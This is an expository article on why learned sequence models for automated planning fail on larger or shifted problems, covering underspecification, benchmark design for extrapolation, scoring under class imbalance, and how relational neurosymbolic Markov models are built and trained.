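# Out-of-distribution generalisation of learned sequence models in planning, and whether neurosymbolic designs help

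## Planning, sequence models and tests outside the training range

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a series of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one, such as a delivery round, an order for stacking crates or a way through a maze. For most of the field's history, a planner was a search program that worked from a hand-written description of the actions. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on solved problems to write out plans directly or predict how a given plan will end. These networks often do well on new problems of the size they trained on and badly on bigger ones. Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on problems outside the range of the training data, including bigger ones. One proposed remedy is a neurosymbolic model, in which explicit symbols and rules are built into the network or around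 it.

### Problems, states and actions

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state describes the world at one moment, and the transition function gives the next state from the current state and the action. Where chance plays a part, as with an enemy that moves unpredictably, the function gives a probability for each possible next state. A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent can carry out from the initial state to reach a state where the goal holds.

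The standard notation is STRIPS, which takes its name from a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. A STRIPS state is the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action has three lists: its preconditions, which must all be in the state before the agent can act, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, write the transition function in one line:

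$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

Blocksworld, the usual toy domain, has some blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block. It needs only four actions (pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack), and the benchmark *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) gives all four in full. Here is the one that puts block x on block y:

**stack(x, y)**
- preconditions: holding(x), clear(y)
- deletes: holding(x), clear(y)
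- adds: on(x, y), clear(x), handempty

Suppose the hand holds block a, and block b stands on the table with nothing on top of it. The state is {holding(a), clear(b), ontable(b)}, which satisfies both preconditions of stack(a, b). The action removes holding(a) and clear(b) and adds on(a, b), clear(a) and handempty, so the new state is {ontable(b), on(a, b), clear(a), handempty}. If the goal was on(a, b), the plan is complete. If block a had still been on the table, holding(a) would have been false, and the agent would have needed pick-up(a) before stack(a, b).

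The letters x and y are placeholders, so the same four actions describe a table with three blocks and a table with three hundred. Relational representations are attractive because they describe a state as objects and the relations between them, so one rule applies to any number of objects. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a game, in which monster M hits player P if both are at the same location L. The rule covers every monster in the game. The obvious alternative is a fixed row of slots (block 1 to block 7, say), each with its own numbers, but a model built on seven slots cannot represent an eighth block.

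### How a sequence model writes a plan

A sequence model reads or produces an ordered series of items one at a time. Most of the relevant models are transformers or recurrent networks.

PlanGPT, a transformer trained only on planning problems, is an example of the first kind. Fritzsche and colleagues illustrate how it works with a small delivery problem. The input is a string of words that lists the facts of the initial state (truck5 is at loc1, pkg1 is at loc1), then a marker, then the goal (pkg1 at loc2), then a second marker that signals where the actions start. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, a program picks one and appends it to the string, and the network runs again on the longer string. The resulting plan is "load" with its truck, package and place, then "move", then "unload", followed by an end marker.

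A transformer connects words through attention. At each position, the network computes a score for every position it can use, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Attention by itself does not account for word order. PlanGPT therefore adds a learned vector for each position number, which causes problems on strings longer than any in training. For example, if no training string had a 400th word, the vector for position 400 was never trained.

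A recurrent network, of which the LSTM is the best-known variety, reads one item at a time and keeps a summary of everything it has read in a fixed-size vector, which it updates with the same weights at every step. It doesn't use position numbers, so it can't run out of them on a long plan, but everything it needs to remember about the plan has to fit in that vector.

Either kind of network can learn to predict the next action or the next state. Predicting actions means learning

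$$p(\pi \mid \Pi) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid \Pi, a_{<t}),$$

the probability of a plan π for a problem Π as a product over its actions, each one conditional on the problem and the actions before it. Nothing in this formula mentions the state after step t. The network must work it out implicitly from the actions, and Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, blame the failure of such planners on long problems on "state drift", a growing mismatch between the real state and whatever the network has kept track of. Their own model takes the current state and the goal and predicts the next state. A program then lists every state that some legal action would reach, picks the one nearest to the prediction, and reads off the action. Each step is legal by construction, but only because the program already has the STRIPS actions.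 The network did not have to learn what is legal.

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, point out that knowing exactly which actions are possible after any sequence of actions is equivalent to distinguishing consistent sequences from inconsistent ones, and that this requires a model to capture the effect of preconditions, additions and deletions correctly. A perfect predictor of possible actions would therefore encode the transition function, at least as far as it affects what can happen next. Training on finished plans is less demanding, because the model only has to predict which action the planner took in the situations in the data.

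### Axes of shift

De Smet and colleagues trained a model on 10-move games played on 10 by 10 grids with one enemy. The model reads the agent's starting square and list of moves, and predicts whether the agent dies. They tested it on 20-move games played on 15 by 15 grids with two enemies. Test games from the same range as the training games are in-distribution, and these larger ones are out-of-distribution.

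An axis of shift is a single property that differs between training and test. The example changes two at once, grid size and number of enemies, and there is no reason to expect a model to handle both equally well. A bigger grid introduces coordinates that never occurred in training. A second enemy adds no new coordinates but requires the model to combine two sources of danger. Longer plans add new sequence positions and more steps over which small errors can build up. In Blocksworld the natural axis is the number of blocks, but adding blocks usually makes plans longer, which shifts a second axis too.

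### What the training loss leaves open

A training loss measures how wrong a model's answers are, and training adjusts the weights until the average loss on the training problems is small. Formally it looks for a model f with a low value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where P is the distribution that the training problems come from and ℓ is the penalty for one answer. If P contains only 10 by 10 grids, the model's answers on a 15 by 15 grid add nothing to this number, good or bad.

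A simpler version of the grid game, in which the enemies stand still and the input includes the grid's width, illustrates the consequence. The model has to learn what happens at the right-hand wall. It could learn that moving right adds one to the agent's column unless the column equals the grid's width, or it could learn the same rule with 10 in place of the width. Every training grid is 10 wide, so both rules fit all the training games, and more games of that width would not distinguish them. The model must also learn when the agent dies. No training game has more than one enemy, so the data fit both a rule that the agent dies when any enemy is on its square and a rule that it dies when the first enemy in the list is on its square.

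The test uses a 15 by 15 grid. The agent starts in row 3, column 8, and makes four moves to the right. The first enemy is in row 9, column 2, and the second is in row 3, column 12.

| Agent stops at | Agent dies if it meets | Final column | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the grid's width | any enemy | 12 | dies (correct) |
| the grid's width | the first enemy | 12 | lives |
| column 10 | any enemy | 10 | lives |
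| column 10 | the first enemy | 10 | lives |

All four combinations have zero training loss. Three are wrong in the same way, so the test cannot distinguish a model with one bad rule from a model with two. A test with only the enemy at column 12 would isolate the wall rule, which is the reason for moving along one axis at a time.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In the grid game, the correct rule does as well in training as the wrong ones, so training doesn't favour it. Models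 trained identically except for the random seed should all fail in the same way when the data favour a wrong rule, but they can behave differently under underspecification.

Networks that perform equally well on data like their training set can follow different rules outside it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules gave the same labels for all of the million training strings. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other requires proper nesting, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones partway through the string. Nesting is more like planning because it has to hold at every step, much as each action's preconditions must hold when the action is taken. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from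 the training distribution. On 1,000 strings with equal numbers but faulty nesting, they fell into clusters, some following the counting rule and some the nesting rule. One-layer models never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and random seed.

A small third cluster of one-layer models classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. The same models did not use this rule on the training data, where it mislabels half of the false strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar input. If they are right, a list of the rules that fit the training data, like the table above, does not cover everything a model might do on other inputs.

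When the training data fit more than one rule equally well, the rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency its design gives it to learn some rules over others before it sees any data. Depth is one source of this bias in the bracket experiment, and the choice of a recurrent network, which favours nesting, is another. The bias is hard to predict in general. For example, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pushed two-layer transformers towards nesting and three-layer ones towards counting.

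Planning calls in particular for a bias towards permutation invariance, the property that renaming or reordering the objects does not change a model's answer (when the answer is a plan, only the names in it change accordingly). Neither the names of objects nor the order in which a problem lists its facts carries any meaning. Fritzsche and colleagues calculate that eight objects and eight available names already allow 40,320 ways of writing the same problem. A plain transformer has to learn from examples that these are all the same. An invariant design would exclude the "first enemy" rule before training starts, but it would not help with the wall. It would not fully solve the enemy problem either, since the rule "the agent dies when all enemies are on its square" is also invariant and fits every game with one enemy.

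More varied data can also break the tie. A single training game on an 8 by 8 grid in which the agent walks into the right-hand wall is enough to rule out the column-10 rule. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer that must find the earlier occurrence of a trigger word and copy the word after it. If the distance between the two occurrences varies enough in training, the network learns the general copying rule; otherwise it learns fixed positions and fails on new contexts.

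### Where the symbols sit

Neurosymbolic designs add a bias more explicitly, and they differ in where they put the symbols. Some put them inside the model as rules. De Smet and colleagues write the known rules of the game into the transition function and leave a neural network to learn how the enemy moves, which the rules do not cover. Others put the symbols in the state representation, which a neural network reads. Garg, Bajpai and Mausam (2020), in *Symbolic Network*, turn each problem into a graph and score the possible actions with one set of weights shared across all problems in a domain. Still others put the symbols outside the model, in a solver or checker. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two such systems built around large language models. In Logic-LM, the language model translates a problem into a formal language and a solver does the reasoning.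 In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes plans and an external program critiques them.

The term "neurosymbolic" is loosely defined, and the types of design it covers can overlap. Gupta and colleagues, for example, use both a relational representation and an external check. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term for networks combined with components such as solvers, logical rules or state-action schemas, so a network that only reads a graph might not qualify. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an older scale with six types and notes that no taxonomy is generally accepted.

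When a neurosymbolic model does better on larger problems, the reason can be hard to identify. In the grid game, someone may write the rule "stop at the grid's width" into the model, while a transformer trained only on ten-column grids has no examples showing whether to stop at column 10 or at the grid's width. If the neurosymbolic model then does better on 15 by 15 grids, the advantage may come from that one rule rather than from logic in general. With the rule "stop at column 10", the same model would have failed consistently on the larger grids. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the question is which knowledge to encode, how strictly and under which assumptions, and that researchers should test how far the benefit depends on that knowledge still being true in the new setting.

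For each experiment, we need to know whether the symbolic design did better outside the training range and, if so, whether this was because of its structure or the information its designers gave it. The clearest way to separate these explanations is to give the plain network the same information by another route, such as training it on grids of several widths, and see whether the gap closes. For some design choices, the two are hard to separate even this way. For example, De Smet and colleagues assume that all enemies behave alike, which is both a choice about the form of the model and a fact about the game that someone had to know.

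## How out-of-distribution tests for planning are built

Building an out-of-distribution test first requires listing the ways problems can differ. In the grid game of De Smet and colleagues, problems differ in grid width, number of moves and number of enemies. Every training game has a grid width of 10, 10 moves and one enemy. The test games use other combinations, such as a width of 15 with 10 moves and one enemy, or a width of 10 with 20 moves and two enemies.

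### Problems as points in a parameter space

The formal version of this procedure comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) build on an existing formalism, the contextual Markov decision process, in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ("Zero-shot" means the model gets no practice on the test problems.) The formalism adds a context c to the usual states, actions and transition function. The context identifies one particular problem and can be a random seed, an ID number or a list of parameters. It determines the initial state, the transition function and the reward, and stays fixed throughout an episode.

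The tester chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. If R(π, C) is the average reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, collects on problems from the set C, the aim is a high R(π, C_test) after training on C_train alone. The generalisation gap is the difference

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\mathrm{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\mathrm{test}}).$$

Researchers often report this gap, but it can be misleading. A policy that acts at random probably has a gap of zero, and a mediocre policy can too if the test problems are easier than the training problems. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) still uses the formalism, applying it to agents that meet unfamiliar gravity or friction.

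Kirk and colleagues' framework fits planning, although they assume that every problem has the same actions. In Blocksworld, adding an eighth block adds actions such as stack(block8, block3) that no seven-block problem contains. The assumption still holds if one counts only the four general actions, such as stack.

### Procgen, MiniHack and the planning competition

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level from a random seed. Agents train on 500 levels in the hard setting or 200 in the easy one, and are tested on the full distribution of levels. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores.

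This test is demanding, but it is in-distribution because the same generator produces the training and test levels. It is also hard to turn into an out-of-distribution test. Kirk and colleagues object that seeds have no internal structure, so level 501 doesn't differ from level 500 in any systematic way, and researchers can't use a seed to request levels with twice as many enemies. They prefer environments that leave some details to chance and let the researcher set the rest.

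*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) presents MiniHack, which builds small levels from the dungeon game NetHack. The researcher writes a description file that draws the map and places monsters and objects, and can leave any of these to chance. One sample file describes a 10 by 10 area with a loop that runs twice, each time drawing a river and placing a random monster. Running the loop four times would double the number of monsters, but also the number of rivers. To change only the number of monsters, the researcher has to put them in a separate loop.

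MiniHack can be used to test extrapolation, but researchers don't always use it that way. According to Kirk and colleagues, the common protocol is to train on everything the generator can produce except a few held-out seeds, which tests for little beyond memorisation. In their MiniHack experiments, De Smet and colleagues did set separate ranges for training and testing.

The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition built extrapolation in from the start. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), in *IPC 2023*, the organisers' slides, list ten domains, each with about 99 easy training problems and 90 test problems (30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard). The entrants never saw the domains beforehand. Under the rules on the IPC 2023 website, they submitted a learning program, which the organisers then ran themselves. The ranges for three of the domains were:

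| Domain | Parameter | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | blocks | 5–30 | 35–150 | 160–500 |
| Ferry | cars | 1–20 | 10–100 | 200–1,000 |
| Ferry | locations | 5–15 | 20–50 | 100–500 |
| Transport | vehicles | 3–6 | 10–20 | 30–50 |
| Transport | packages | 1–15 | 5–45 | 20–200 |
| Transport | locations | 5–15 | 20–40 | 50–100 |
| Transport | packages a vehicle can hold | 2 | 4 | 10 |

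The largest Blocksworld problem has almost 17 times as many blocks as the largest easy one. Transport changes four parameters at once, so a failure on its hard problems could come from any one of them or a combination. As the last row shows, every vehicle in the easy range holds exactly two packages, so a model trained on those problems has no evidence that capacity can vary.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and plan length

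Fritzsche and colleagues made separate test sets for interpolation and extrapolation. They trained their Blocksworld models on problems with 4, 6 and 7 blocks. The interpolation set has problems with 5 blocks, a size missing from the training set but within its range, and the extrapolation set has problems with 9 to 17. They used problems with 8 blocks as a validation set to choose which saved version of each network to test. The networks don't train on those problems, but the selection favours versions that can already handle one more block than the largest training problems, which is a good reason to start the extrapolation set at 9.

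With two or more parameters there is a case in between. Kirk and colleagues imagine a simulator in which training varies friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses two familiar values in an unfamiliar combination, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is plain extrapolation. (They also describe the in-between region as the convex hull of the training points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Their own example falls outside that hull, so "familiar values, new combination" is the safer definition.)

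Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be harder than interpolation, and harder still when the training values cover a narrow range. A policy trained with various numbers of objects may learn to treat the number as variable. In the game of De Smet and colleagues, the training range for enemies is a single value, the narrowest possible. For tests of this kind, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary reinforcement learner to handle unseen values correctly, and they think it will need prior knowledge, such as a strong inductive bias.

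In Gripper, one of the domains that Fritzsche and colleagues used, a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B. For an even number n of balls, the shortest plan has n pick-ups, n drops and n − 1 moves between the rooms, or 3n − 1 actions. The training problems have at most 8 balls and the largest test problems have 42, so the shortest plan grows from 23 actions to 125. If a transformer fails at 42 balls, it may have lost track of the balls, or its position vectors for the later part of the plan may be untrained. The score would be the same in either case, although the two problems need different fixes. A test could help separate them by adding balls that are already in room B, which increases the number of objects without lengthening the plan.

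De Smet and colleagues tested all eight combinations of two grid widths, two lengths and two numbers of enemies. One combination is the training setting, and three others each differ from it in exactly one parameter, so a reader can look at the shifts separately and then together.

### Overlap, leaked names and cut-offs

A well-chosen range doesn't help if the test problems were in the training set. Fritzsche and colleagues checked this for PlanGPT in Visitall, a domain in which an agent must visit the cells of a grid. Of the 6,231 test files, 1,931 (31%) were identical to training files. Of the 2,419 distinct initial states in the test set, 2,418 also occurred in training. Problems with the same initial state can have different goals, but a memorised tour of the whole grid from that starting cell would solve them all. They looked for overlap only in Visitall, so its extent in PlanGPT's other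 domains is unknown.

An experiment with Procgen shows that memorisation can look like skill. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing the same agents on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the games.

Object names can also give a model information about the problem. In PlanGPT's Visitall problems, cells have names like loc-x1-y2, which include their coordinates, so a model can work out which cells are neighbours without using the facts that state it. Fritzsche and colleagues replaced the names with random ones, which doesn't change the problem, and reran the published models. Coverage fell from 93.8% to 0 in Visitall but barely changed in Blocksworld (99.55% to 99.36%), where names carry no information. They tried only one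 random renaming per domain, though a fall to zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

I think it is fair to object that the Visitall model never had a chance to learn from the connection facts, since the names made them redundant, and that renaming is itself a shift away from the training data. But that doesn't make the original score better evidence about larger grids. A larger grid has cells such as loc-x12-y3, and if no training grid was that wide, the model has not learned what that name refers to.

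A limit on output length can also decide the result. Fritzsche and colleagues stop a network once it has written more than 500 tokens, the word-like units of its output. In Gripper, a pick-up or a drop takes four tokens (the action, the ball, the room and the gripper) and a move takes three, so the shortest plan for 42 balls fits within the limit at 459 tokens. A network that had learned to carry one ball at a time would need 473 tokens for 34 balls and 501 for 36. Its coverage would be perfect up to 34 balls and zero from 36 on, which would look like a failure to extrapolate even though its method works for any number of balls.

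Time limits also affect the results. The planning competition allowed 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per test problem, on one processor core without a graphics card. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas note that Muninn, an entry based on relational neural networks, was built for graphics cards, so the hardware may explain some of its failures to produce a plan. A test report can reduce this problem by counting invalid plans separately from runs that hit a limit.

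### Scores when the class balance moves

A program can check whether a plan works, so coverage is a natural score for models that write plans. Scoring models that predict how a plan ends needs more care, because the share of each outcome can change with the shift. In the training games of De Smet and colleagues, the agent dies 17.2% of the time. This rises to 89.0% with 20 moves instead of 10, and to 99.0% with a second enemy as well, but falls to 9.9% when only the grid is larger. A program that always answers "dies" would therefore have an accuracy of 17.2% on the training distribution and 99.0% on the test with 20 moves and a second enemy.

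Two common alternatives to accuracy start from four counts. With "dies" as the positive class, true positives (TP) are deaths that the model predicted and false negatives (FN) are deaths it missed. True negatives (TN) are survivals it predicted and false positives (FP) are survivals it took for deaths. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

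F1 combines precision, the share of predicted deaths that were real, with recall, the share of real deaths that the model predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

True negatives don't appear in F1 at all, which is why it goes wrong when positives are very common. Let p be the share of positives among n games, and let a classifier always answer "yes". It gets every positive right, so TP = pn and FN = 0. It gets every negative wrong, so FP = (1 − p)n and TN = 0. Then

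$$F_1 = \frac{2pn}{2pn + (1-p)n} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2, or 50%, whatever p is.

| Share of positives | F1 of always "yes" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | 0.29 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 89% | 0.94 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.995 | 50% |

An F1 of 0.98 on the last of these tests is slightly lower than the score of a program that always answers "dies". If "lives" were the positive class, that program's F1 would be 0.

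Balanced accuracy is noisy when one class is rare. If 99% of 1,000 test games end in death, only ten end in survival, and each of those counts for five percentage points of the score. The tester can generate more games that end in survival or report the accuracy on each class with its uncertainty.

### What to compare against

A program that always answers "yes" is only one simple baseline, and a fair test reports the score of the best trivial predictor for every setting. For models that write plans, the equivalent baseline is a program that picks legal actions at random. This baseline matters most when a filter blocks illegal actions, as in some of the tests by Fritzsche and colleagues, because the filter and some luck may be enough to reach the goal on small problems.

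Including a classical planner as a baseline shows whether learning improved the results. In the 2023 competition, each solved problem earned up to one point, depending on the length of the plan. The winning entry, GOFAI, scored 508.5 over the ten domains, and Muninn scored 226.3. The baseline, LAMA, a search-based planner from 2010 that learns nothing from the training problems, scored 517.6. Comparing learners only with each other would not have shown that the winner scored below a planner that does no learning. LAMA has to be given the STRIPS actions, however, so it cannot replace a model that has to learn them.

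The most important comparison for neurosymbolic designs is with a neural model that has the same knowledge, but this is also the hardest to arrange. De Smet and colleagues test a version of their own model with a neural network in place of the logical rules. This measures what the rules contribute, but not whether a network could have used the same facts in another form. Fritzsche and colleagues make their comparison more even in some respects. They randomise object names for PlanGPT as well as for their own models, apply the same legality filter to both, and, in a further experiment, add their new training objective to PlanGPT.

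A transformer meant to learn the grid game's wall rule from grids of several widths could be trained on widths of 8, 9, 11 and 12. These would show that the wall moves with the grid and leave 15 for the test. If the training widths included 15, the 15 by 15 test would no longer be outside the training range on that axis, because the transformer would have seen grids of that width as well as evidence of the rule.

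## How a relational neurosymbolic Markov model works

De Smet and colleagues call their model of the grid game a relational neurosymbolic Markov model, or NeSy-MM. It follows a game one step at a time, a structure it takes from the hidden Markov model, a statistical tool from the 1960s. NeSy-MM adds logical rules and neural networks to that structure.

### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model describes a process that an observer sees only indirectly. At each time t the process is in a hidden state $X_t$, such as the square a monster stands on, and produces an observation $Z_t$, such as whether the monster hits the player. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. The probability of a whole history is then a product of small factors:

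$$p(X, Z) = p(X_0)\,p(Z_0 \mid X_0)\prod_{t} p(X_{t+1} \mid X_t)\,p(Z_{t+1} \mid X_{t+1}).$$

A monster that makes ten moves on a 10 by 10 grid could in principle have any of 10²² histories (eleven positions with 100 options each). The model needs only a table of 100 × 100 transition probabilities, which it reuses at every step, so it can handle longer games without new parameters. A larger grid would require more parameters because the table has no entries for the added squares.

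The Markov assumption restricts what a state can leave out. If a monster keeps chasing for three moves after it loses sight of the player, the state must include how many moves ago it lost sight. A state that contains only positions would give the wrong probabilities for the monster's next move.

### Rules with probabilities

A NeSy-MM describes the state as facts about objects and uses rules to derive further facts. Every fact in an ordinary logic program is true. *VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) presents an older system based on ProbLog, a logic programming language that also allows facts to have probabilities. These probabilistic facts are independent of each other.

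De Smet and colleagues use a small example in which a monster hits the player if it is close and not clumsy. The monster is clumsy with probability 0.75. Suppose it is close with probability 0.6. There are four possible worlds:

| Close | Clumsy | Probability | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | no |
| yes | no | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | no |
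| no | no | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | no |

The probability of a hit is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where the rule makes it true. Here there is only one such world, so the probability is 0.15.

The 0.6 can come from a neural network. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the neural predicate, a fact whose probability a network outputs. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) extends the idea to continuous quantities. In De Smet and colleagues' example, a network takes an image and outputs a normal distribution for each character's position, and the program computes the probability that the distance between them is below 2. Replacing the network with a fixed probability gives an ordinary probabilistic logic program, which becomes an ordinary logic program if that probability is 1.

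The training signal can pass through the rules to the network. The rules calculate the probability of a hit as 0.25 times the network's probability that the monster is close, so an estimate of 0.6 gives a prediction of 0.15. If the monster did hit in that game, training raises the 0.6. The network can learn to judge distance this way without anyone labelling distances.

### Neural and symbolic states

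In a NeSy-MM the state has two parts, $X_t = (N_t, S_t)$. The neural part N holds raw data such as an image, and the symbolic part S holds facts such as the player's square. The factorisation becomes

$$p_\varphi(S_0 \mid N_0)\,p(N_0)\,p(Z_0 \mid S_0)\prod_{t} p_\varphi(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, N_{t+1})\,p(N_{t+1})\,p(Z_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}),$$

where φ stands for the weights of the neural networks. The main difference from the hidden Markov model is the transition factor $p_\varphi(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, N_{t+1})$. It can be a logical rule, a neural network or a combination of the two.

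The grid game with enemies combines logical rules with a neural network. Logical rules define the agent's movement, so the action "right" adds one to its column unless there is a wall. A neural network gives a probability to each of the enemy's eight possible moves. Logical rules also determine whether an enemy in its new position harms the agent. Each observation records only whether an enemy hit the agent, so the network has to learn the enemies' movement patterns from the hits they cause.

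Most neurosymbolic systems use neural networks only to turn images into facts. De Smet and colleagues could not run any existing neurosymbolic system on the enemy game, because none had an effective way to use a neural network in the transition between states.

A program can also impose a condition on a whole sequence. In a second example, De Smet and colleagues define the player as safe when the monster is at a distance of more than 2, and require "safe" to hold at every step from 0 to T. The model then assigns probability zero to any history that breaks the condition. This guarantee covers the model's histories, and it applies to the real game only as far as the rules and the learned parts are right.

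### Inference and the gradient problem

Adding up all possible histories takes too much computation for long games, so a NeSy-MM approximates the sum with a particle filter. The filter keeps many particles, each a concrete guess at the current state. An ordinary particle filter moves each particle forward at random according to the transition, weights it by how well it fits the new observation, and then resamples by copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

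With 100 particles and the monster from the table, only about 15 random draws will have a monster that is close and not clumsy. If the observation is that the monster hit the player, the other 85 draws contradict it and get weight zero, and resampling replaces them with copies of the 15.

This works well for prediction but badly for training, which requires computing how a small change in the network's weights changes the result. If the network's 0.6 rises to 0.601, usually the same particles survive and the result stays the same. Occasionally a different particle survives and the result jumps. The derivative through this choice is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to work out how to adjust the weights.

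De Smet and colleagues avoid resampling with a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, which replaces part of the random sampling with exact calculation. When the state consists of facts with finitely many values, logical inference can compute the distribution of the next state given the current state and the new observation. No particle then contradicts the observation, so the filter doesn't have to discard any. In the example, only one of the four worlds is consistent with a hit, so all 100 particles move to that world. If no hit is observed, the other three worlds remain, and dividing their probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 by their sum of 0.85 gives about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

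The update that De Smet and colleagues give is

$$p_\varphi(X_{t+1} \mid Z_{0:t+1}) = \int p_\varphi(X_{t+1} \mid x_t, Z_{t+1})\,p_\varphi(x_t \mid Z_{0:t})\,dx_t.$$

The first factor is the exact step, and the second is the set of particles from the previous step. Bayes' rule also requires reweighting each old state $x_t$, because a hit now makes it more likely that the monster was nearby one step earlier. The formula omits this reweighting, so it is exact only when the new observation carries no information about the previous state.

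Some randomness remains, because the filter still draws a concrete next state from the exact distribution before it moves on. Training gets a gradient past this draw with the log-derivative trick,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)\,\nabla \log p(x)],$$

where f(x) is a score for the sampled state, such as how well it predicts the rest of the game. The trick raises the probability of samples in proportion to their scores. It needs the exact probability p(x) of each sample, which the exact step has just calculated.

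On its own, the trick gives very noisy gradients. RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"; Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) refines it by subtracting from each sample's score the average score of the other samples. If four samples score 1, 1, 1 and 0, each of the first three gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the last gets 0 − 1 = −1. If all four score 1, each gets 0, whereas the plain trick would make all four more likely even though none scored better than the others. The average subtracted from a sample's score doesn't depend on that sample, so the gradient stays correct on average and usually becomes much less noisy.

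The exact step can become too large. A player and a monster on a 100-square grid have 10,000 joint positions, and a second monster raises this to a million. De Smet and colleagues therefore split the state into clusters that are independent of each other given the previous state and the observation. With one cluster per character, the program handles 300 positions instead of a million. This split is sometimes impossible. For example, if the observation is that some monster hit the player, the two monsters' positions are no longer independent, because learning that one was far away makes the other the likely attacker.

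Exact calculation is rarely possible for continuous quantities, so the model uses an ordinary particle filter with a different gradient method for them and computes only the finite part exactly.

### Why the design can transfer

The movement rule refers to the agent's current square and the square next to it, so it applies unchanged on a 15 by 15 grid. The enemy network's output is also relative, because the same eight moves are available wherever the enemy stands and the program adds the chosen move to the enemy's position.

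The main baseline, the Deep-HMM, uses neural networks in place of the logical rules and has an absolute output instead. De Smet and colleagues built it in the same framework, so it uses the same inference and training methods. It predicts the next position as one of (N + 2)² cells, the grid plus a border of walls, which makes 144 cells for N = 10 and 289 for N = 15. A network with 144 outputs has no outputs for the other 145 cells, so the Deep-HMM can't run on the larger grid. Adding outputs would not help much, because training on the small grid would give no examples for them.

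This failure comes from how the Deep-HMM encodes positions, not from its lack of logical rules. A neural transition that outputs relative moves would run on any grid without hand-written rules, though it would still have to learn where the walls are. The NeSy-MM has both the rules and the relative encoding, while the Deep-HMM has neither, so comparing the two models does not separate the effects of these differences. Relative output also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the enemy network still has to produce sensible moves in positions that never occurred in training.

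The number of enemies can also change without any new parameters, because the hit rule covers every monster. If two enemies each hit independently with probability 0.3, the probability of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.3) = 0.51.$$

A third enemy would raise it to 0.657. The designers supply the "any enemy" rule, which training games with one enemy leave open.

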